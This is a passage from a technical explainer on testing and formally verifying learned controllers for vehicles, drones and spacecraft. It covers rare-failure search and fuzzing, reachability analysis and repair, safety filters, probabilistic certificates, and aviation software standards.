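The rule is also easy to misuse when choosing between controllers. Suppose a team trains 20 networks that each fail in 0.3% of runs, and installs the first one to complete 1000 runs without a failure. Each network has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The team would then quote 95% confidence for a result that 20 networks this bad would produce more often than not. To avoid this, the team has to test the chosen network again on fresh runs.

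The rule also assumes that the test runs resemble the runs in service. A thousand runs without a failure on dry roads are weak evidence of how the controller will behave on ice, and a thousand 20-second runs can easily miss a failure that builds up over ten minutes.

### Searching for rare failures

If failures are rare, most random tests are wasted on situations the controller handles easily. The 2018 paper *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* helped start research into more efficient testing. In its driving example, the penalty for a crash is so large that any controller that crashes more than once per 100 million miles has a negative expected return. Ruling out such a crash rate by random testing would take 300 million miles without a crash.

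*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) trains a second network to predict, from the starting conditions, how likely the controller is to fail. Because a good controller rarely fails, the network learns from data recorded during training, when weaker versions of the controller failed more often, presumably in many of the same situations. The tester then concentrates on starting conditions with a high predicted risk. In two comparisons, this found failures with 198 and 3100 times fewer samples.

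The number of failures a testing method finds depends on how the evaluation counts them. *DreamTest* (2026), which uses a learned model of the environment to predict how a test would unfold, identifies two problems in earlier evaluations. A failure recorded during training may no longer occur with the final controller, and a search that starts from known failures can score well by finding the same ones again. *DreamTest* therefore reruns every test with the final controller and counts only new failures. On average, it still finds more of them than the methods it was compared with across three benchmarks.

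Another approach is *fuzzing*, a software testing method in which a program generates many inputs and keeps mutating the promising ones. MDPFuzz, a 2022 fuzzer for learned controllers, keeps a pool of starting states and favours mutating those where a small change makes a large difference to the total reward. It adds a mutated state to the pool if the state lowers the reward or leads to unfamiliar behaviour, as measured by a statistical model of all the states seen so far.

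In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) rebuilt MDPFuzz and tested it on seven tasks. They confirmed that it finds faults, but in most cases a simpler version without the familiarity model found more. They also found serious bugs in the original code. In one task, the program stored references to the starting states rather than copies, so the pool filled with the final states of finished runs. In another, about a fifth of the mutations changed nothing.

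Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared an updated MDPFuzz with four other fuzzers and with plain random testing. Each method had 12 hours per task. These are the results for random testing and three of the fuzzers on a two-legged walking robot and in a driving simulator:

| Method | Walker: tests | Walker: crashes | Driving: tests | Driving: crashes |
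|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8026 (1.8%) | 2377 | 157 (6.6%) |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 (3.3%) | 1909 | 291 (15.2%) |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7330 (5.6%) | 2175 | 195 (9.0%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7413 | 97 (1.3%) | 2067 | 77 (3.8%) |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in both the walker and driving tasks, although its driving results varied widely between repetitions. Its driving crashes fell into only two groups of similar behaviour, compared with about six for random testing. Random testing came second on the walker because it spends no time deciding what to test next. Different methods rarely found crashes from the same starting conditions, so a team that uses only one fuzzer will probably miss failures that another would find.

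The advantage of directed search over random testing looks much smaller here than in the 2018 paper. It finds two or three times as many crashes per test, rather than hundreds of times as many. This is probably because these controllers fail in 1% to 7% of random tests, so their failures are easy to find without guidance. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about one-in-a-million failures, where directed search should help most.

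Some random situations are impossible for any controller, so Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, independently trained controller completed the same test. This excludes impossible tests, but it also hides any weakness that both controllers share.

A directed search picks difficult tests on purpose, so its crash rate differs from the controller's real failure rate. Testers can correct for this if they know how much more often the search picks each situation than it would occur in use. Suppose all failures come from situations that make up one in a million real starts, and the search draws half of its tests from them. If the controller fails in 20% of the tests drawn from those situations, its real failure rate is 0.2 per million starts. This technique, *importance sampling*, can measure very small rates with few runs. But it gives a badly misleading answer if the search never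 samples another situation that causes failures. A search that finds no failures may also have missed such a situation, and without the correction it gives no upper limit on the failure rate.

### Checking one decision at a time

A proof has to cover every situation in a region, including those nobody has tried. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) starts with the easiest version of the problem, which is checking single decisions. Its example is a robot that can drive forward, left or right. When there is an obstacle straight ahead, the robot must never choose forward, even if its distance readings are slightly wrong. The verification program has to check this for every combination of readings within the error range.

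One way to verify the controller is to search for a combination of inputs that makes the network choose forward. An exact solver either finds one or proves that none exists, but the problem is NP-hard, and the solver's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Calculating bounds on the network's outputs is faster, but the bounds can be too loose to prove that no such combination exists.

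A very small network shows both the difficulty and the usual remedy. Let its output be

$$y=\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-1),$$

and suppose that a negative output is unsafe. For inputs between 0 and 2, the first term is between 0 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 1. Subtracting the intervals puts $y$ between $-1$ and 2, so the check is inconclusive, although the true output is never below 0. The program can split the input range at 1 and try again. Below 1, the second term is zero and $y$ is between 0 and 1. Above 1, the first term is at least 1 and the second at most 1, so $y$ can't be negative there either. Two easy calculations have replaced one that failed. In a large network, the program may have to split the range an enormous number of times.

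Marzari and colleagues consider these single-step methods the most mature tools in the field. But a controller can choose an acceptable acceleration at every step and still leave the car approaching an obstacle too fast to stop. To rule that out, the proof has to include the car's motion.

### Following every run at once

*Closed-loop reachability analysis* follows a set of states instead of a single run. The program starts with a region that contains every covered starting state and calculates a region certain to contain every possible next state. If the new region doesn't touch the failure set, the program repeats the calculation from the new region.

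In this example, the controller from the first section, $a=0.2\,(d-30)+0.8\,v$, follows a leading car that holds its speed. The starting region is a box with gaps from 38 to 42 metres and relative speeds from $-1$ to 1 metre per second. After one second, the gap $d+v$ is between 37 and 43 metres.

The range a program computes for the new relative speed depends on how it does the calculation. The acceleration is between 0.8 and 3.2, so subtracting it from the old relative speed gives a range from $-4.2$ to 0.2. This range is too wide because it combines the highest relative speed with the acceleration the controller chooses for the lowest. Substituting the controller's formula first gives $v'=0.2v-0.2(d-30)$, which narrows the range to between $-2.6$ and $-1.4$.

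Even with the careful calculation, each box includes combinations of gap and speed that can't occur together, and these errors add up. The boxes for this car eventually grow by 20% per second, while the real deviations shrink by about 37% per second. After 14 seconds, the box includes a collision, even though every real run is by then within about 5 centimetres of the 30-metre target.

The program can avoid this problem by working out the effect of three seconds in a single formula before it draws the next box. The boxes then eventually shrink by about 10% every three seconds. Once a later box lies inside an earlier one, no run can leave the region that the program has already covered, so a finite calculation proves safety for all time. The first method fails to prove this for the same controller. For a neural network, longer formulas make the bounds slower to compute, and Marzari and colleagues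 note that closed-loop methods generally become more conservative as the time horizon grows.

The program also has to check what happens between decisions. Suppose the car in the simulation by Kresse and colleagues is 10 centimetres from the one ahead, closes at 5 metres per second, and brakes at 100 metres per second squared. A tenth of a second later, at the next decision, the gap is again 10 centimetres. In between, it was

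$$0.1-5\times0.05+\tfrac12\times100\times0.05^2=-0.025\text{ metres},$$

which means that the cars collided. A check of the decision times alone would miss this. Kresse and colleagues therefore calculate a *tube*, a region that contains all positions throughout each interval.

The controllers of Kresse and colleagues are easier to verify than ordinary neural networks. Training produces a digital circuit that divides the states into a fixed grid of cells and uses one action for each cell. The verification program cuts each box of states along the cell boundaries, so it knows the exact action within each resulting box and doesn't have to bound a network's outputs. Kresse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such circuits performed about as well as conventional networks, even on a simulated humanoid.

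### Repairing a controller that fails the check

When a box touches the failure set, the proof fails, either because the controller is unsafe or because the bounds are too loose. Kresse and colleagues developed ReachECO, a program that uses the failed proof to change the controller until a proof succeeds.

When the check fails on a box, ReachECO looks for another action that would keep that box safe. If there is none, the mistake happened earlier, so the program goes back one decision and looks for an action there that allows two safe steps. It continues backwards, and can record regions from which no action helps to avoid searching them again. Different boxes may need different actions in the same cell, but the controller allows only one action per cell. A constraint solver searches for a set of actions that works for all boxes, keeping them close to the original ones where possible. The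 check then resumes from the earliest step that the changes affect.

Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller the program certifies is safe within the model, and that the program always stops, though it may stop without a result. If the program tries every available action and the solver doesn't run out of time, it finds a repair whenever these bounds can certify one.

For cruise control, ReachECO certified all five controllers for unlimited time. The proof covers about 96% of the states in which the car is approaching, the gap is below 100 metres and braking can still prevent a crash. Verification and repair took about 19 seconds per controller when the program was given only the requirement that the gap stay above zero. On average, the repair changed the action in about 13% of states, mostly close to the boundary where a crash becomes unavoidable. A comparison method that retrained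 the controller on the failures had to be given this boundary in advance, and it changed the action in 97% of states.

The repair also raised the mean reward from 2434 to 3861. The original controllers crashed in about 25% of runs. If an early crash turns a run worth 3861 into one worth $-2000$, removing the crashes should raise the average by about 1440, close to the observed gain of 1427. The gain therefore doesn't mean that proofs generally improve performance.

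More training on a better reward did not achieve the same result. Kresse and colleagues took a conventional network for this task and trained it for another 200,000 steps, using the smallest gap so far in the run as the reward. This reward suits collisions better because it measures the worst moment of a run rather than a total. They repeated the training five times and tested ten versions from each. Every version crashed in some tests, and in some cases the original reward fell sharply. The tests began just short of the point where a crash becomes unavoidable, so they were harder than ordinary driving, and their crash rates can't be compared with the earlier 12% to 33%.

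In another task, a car had to steer past two obstacles. The trained controller completed 1000 sampled runs without entering an unsafe state, but the reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed the steering in 39 cells, and after 42 seconds the controller passed the analysis. The sampled runs almost never visited some of those cells. The original controller may have had a rare fault there, or it may have been safe and the boxes used in the analysis too large. 1000 clean runs can't rule out a fault that occurs in less than 0.3% of runs. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but the repaired controller is safe in the model.

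The third task was to dock a spacecraft without exceeding a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches the dock. The proof had to follow the boxes for more than 850 steps, and took between 15 minutes and just over an hour for each of three controllers. One controller passed unchanged, but it broke the speed limit in 4.4% of test runs that started on a circle 130 metres from the dock, where training had also started. The two results are compatible because the certificate covers a different set of starting states. A certificate is of little use without a clear description of the states it covers.

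### Filters that correct the action

Instead of proving that the learned controller is safe, engineers can add something that makes it safe, or train it so that a proof becomes easier. The main options differ in what they need and what they prove:

| Addition | What engineers need | What they can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | A model of the dynamics and a set that the machine can always stay in | The machine never leaves this set |
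| Shield | All possible next states for each action, and a safe alternative | The machine never enters the failure set |
| Supermartingale certificate | The probabilities of all disturbances | An upper limit on the chance of ever failing |
| Verification during training | A model through which the program can calculate gradients | Nothing by itself, but a later proof is more likely to succeed |

A *barrier function* $h$ is a function of the state that is positive inside a safe set and zero on its boundary. The controller may reduce $h$, but only at a limited rate:

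$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h,$$

where α is a positive constant. Under this rule, $h$ can fall no faster than an exponential curve that approaches zero, so it never becomes negative.

For the car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared, a suitable choice is the gap minus the braking distance, $h=d-c^2/16$, where $c$ is the closing speed. If the car brakes at rate $b$, then $dh/dt=-c+cb/8$, and the rule becomes

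$$b\ge 8\Big(1-\frac{\alpha h}{c}\Big).$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ per second and a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the car may coast at a gap of 65 metres. At 45 metres it must brake at a rate of 4 or more, and at 25 metres it must brake fully. A *safety filter* applies this rule to the learned controller. If the controller outputs a braking rate of 1 at 45 metres, the filter raises it to 4, but it would leave a rate of 6 unchanged. The proof holds even if the value function is completely wrong.

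Finding $h$ is the difficult part. For the car, it follows from the braking distance, but for a drone with limited thrust there is usually no simple formula. Yun and colleagues instead simulate the backup controller mentioned earlier and define the safe set as the states from which that controller succeeds in time. The backup controller doesn't need its own proof, since a poor one only makes the set smaller.

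Yun and colleagues tested this method on a vehicle that must stay in its lane and on a drone with ten state variables that flies a vertical loop. Every run was safe, and the controllers earned more reward than every other method in the comparison. The main controller was trained with the filter in place, so it could learn to work within the limits instead of having its actions corrected afterwards. The theorem assumes that the dynamics are known exactly and contain no randomness. In practice, the filter checks the simulated path only at a finite number of points, so the proof also requires frequent enough decisions and smooth enough motion between them.

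A *shield* also replaces dangerous actions. In a system with finitely many states, a program can find these actions by elimination. It first removes the failure states, then repeatedly removes every state in which each action might lead to a removed state, until there are none left to remove. The remaining states form the viability kernel, and the shield replaces any action that might lead out of it. The program needs to know which next states are possible, but not their probabilities.

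Marzari and colleagues note that shields have so far worked mainly in small, discrete tasks. A simpler arrangement for larger systems uses two controllers. Kresse and colleagues describe a version that Maderbacher and colleagues proposed in 2025, in which a high-performance controller acts only inside a region from which recovery is certified, and a baseline controller takes over elsewhere. The baseline must be able to recover the system, but it can be slow or uncomfortable because it acts only in emergencies.

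A shield doesn't ensure that the robot completes its task. If the learned controller keeps steering toward a wall and the shield keeps stopping it, the robot stays safe but never reaches its destination.

### Certificates for random systems

In many systems, no controller can avoid failure with certainty, and the most that a proof can provide is a limit on its probability. A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. Suppose engineers find a function $V$ of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every failure state, and satisfies

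$$\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s]\le V(s)$$

in all other states. Then the probability of ever failing from $s_0$ is at most $V(s_0)$.

To see why, stop each run when it fails or after $N$ steps, whichever comes first. The expected value of $V$ at that moment can't exceed $V(s_0)$. $V$ is at least 1 on runs that failed and at least 0 on the others, so its expected value is at least the probability of failure within $N$ steps. That probability is therefore at most $V(s_0)$. Since this holds for every $N$, it also holds without a time limit.

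For example, suppose traffic makes the gap to the next car grow by a metre with probability 0.6 and shrink by a metre with probability 0.4 at each step. The function $V(d)=(2/3)^d$ equals 1 at a gap of zero, and its expected next value is

$$0.6\,\big(\tfrac23\big)^{d+1}+0.4\,\big(\tfrac23\big)^{d-1}=\big(\tfrac23\big)^{d}.$$

From a gap of 30 metres, the chance of ever colliding is therefore at most about 5 in a million. Testing would need about 600,000 collision-free runs to support the same limit, and that limit would apply only for the duration of the runs. The calculation also has no discount factor, so a collision in the distant future counts fully.

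The result depends heavily on the probabilities. If the gap shrinks with probability 0.45 rather than 0.4, the same argument gives a limit of 2.4 in a thousand, more than 400 times higher. Engineers who can't measure the disturbances accurately have to assume the worst plausible values.

For a complicated machine, engineers can train a second neural network to serve as $V$. They must then prove that the inequality holds in every state, which again requires bounding a network's output. Marzari and colleagues make the same point about learned Lyapunov and barrier functions, and conclude that such certificates shift the burden of verification instead of removing it.

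### Verification during training

A controller can be safe and still be hard to prove safe, because of how its network combines the inputs. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) therefore run a fast reachability calculation in every training step, which computes boxes that enclose the states the system could reach. The training objective penalises boxes that are large, overlap an obstacle or lie far from the goal. The program can calculate how each network weight affects the boxes, so it can adjust the weights to reduce these penalties.

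Chaudhury and colleagues trained controllers to steer a simulated vehicle between two obstacles. With a simple linear controller, all the sampled runs missed the obstacles, but the calculated boxes touched one, so the controller was not proved safe. With a neural network, the boxes also missed both obstacles, and the vehicle reached its goal in 24 steps. In a separate comparison, two networks drove almost identically, but the one trained with a heavier penalty on box size had much tighter boxes. A fast verifier could prove more about that network, although it was no safer in practice.

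They also trained a controller to fly a drone with six state variables past two obstacles in 20 steps. The starting regions in these experiments were small. In the vehicle's first task, for instance, each variable had an uncertainty of only 0.1.

During training, the boxes enter the objective only as penalties, so the finished controller may still violate the specification, as Chaudhury and colleagues acknowledge. Penalties for failure have a similar problem. Here, however, the same calculation can be used after training to check whether the boxes miss the obstacles. If they do, this proves that the controller avoids the obstacles from every starting point in the region.

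Controllers that work from camera images are harder still, because nobody has an exact formula for what a camera will see. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, train a network to generate images for each state, with extra inputs that represent variations such as lighting. For a given start, they verify that the controller stays safe over a fixed number of steps for every image the generator can produce. Then they repeat this for $N$ random starts. If a fraction $\hat\alpha$ of them pass, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the probability that a new start is safe is at least

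$$\hat\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

If all 1000 starts pass, this formula gives a lower bound of 95.7% on the pass rate at 95% confidence. The Rule of Three gives a higher bound, 99.7%, but applies only when no starts fail, while this formula also works when some do. With either method, the number of random starts limits how strong the claim can be, however thoroughly each start is checked.

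Ma and colleagues also use the bounds in training, and focus more on starting states that are difficult to verify. In simulated aircraft landing, and in lane following both in simulation and with a small physical car, they report considerably stronger safety than earlier methods for vision-based control. The guarantee assumes that every real image is close to one the generator can produce. If the training images contain no fog, the generator probably can't produce foggy images, and the guarantee doesn't cover a foggy day.

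### Wrong models, large systems and lost performance

The same limitation applies to every proof in this section. The cruise-control certificate assumes that the leading car holds its speed. Suppose the leading car drives at 10 metres per second and the follower at 30, and either can brake at 8 metres per second squared. If the leader holds its speed, the follower needs 25 metres to avoid a crash. If the leader may brake fully at any moment, it needs

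$$\frac{30^2-10^2}{2\times8}=50\text{ metres}.$$

A gap of 30 metres is therefore safe in one model and can end in an unavoidable crash in the other. Engineers can include braking in the analysis by making each box large enough to contain the result of every action the leader could take. The certified controller then keeps a longer distance, which protects it against a real danger but uses the road less efficiently.

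A proof about a model is useful because it narrows the question from whether the controller will ever do something dangerous to whether the model covers what the real system does. Engineers can investigate this by measuring brakes, sensors and delays. Testing a controller only in simulation also relies on a model, but does not cover every case in that model.

The number of state variables is a more serious obstacle, as it is for value iteration. Dividing each variable into ten intervals gives $10^4$ boxes for the docking spacecraft, which has four variables, and $10^{10}$ for the drone, which has ten. Reachability analysis takes less computation than these counts suggest, because it follows only the boxes that the controller can reach, and the approach by Yun and colleagues uses no boxes. Even so, Kresse and colleagues call higher-dimensional systems the most important challenge for their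 method. None of the proofs described here covers a full humanoid.

The evidence on lost performance is more encouraging. In the docking task, repair left the average reward of two controllers unchanged and slightly raised that of the third, which had been unsafe in 24% of tests from the certified region. The filtered drone also scored higher than its competitors. However, these are small tasks in which the safest behaviour hardly conflicts with the reward. A larger loss is likely where the machine earns most of its reward close to the failure set, as a racing drone does when it cuts a corner.

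### Proof and process in aviation

Three billion hours of testing is infeasible for conventional aircraft software too, and regulators don't require it. The limit of $10^{-9}$ applies to the failure of an aircraft function, and engineers calculate the probability of that failure largely from the failure rates of physical parts. For software they follow the DO-178C development standard, which sets rules for how developers work and doesn't assign a failure probability to the code. The rules are stricter when an error would have more serious consequences. Developers have to trace each software requirement to the code that implements it, and at the strictest level their tests have to show that every condition in the code can change the outcome of a decision.

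Conventional software verification, which traces requirements to code and measures test coverage, suits learned controllers badly. Engineers cannot trace a requirement such as keeping a safe distance to any individual weight in the network, because no single weight implements it. Test coverage also means little, because a typical network carries out nearly the same multiplications and additions for every input. A few runs can therefore exercise almost all of its code, even if the weights are dangerous.

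DO-333, a supplement to the standard, allows developers to replace some tests with formal proofs. For a learned controller, such a proof would need a precise specification and a justified model of the aircraft, and the training reward provides neither.
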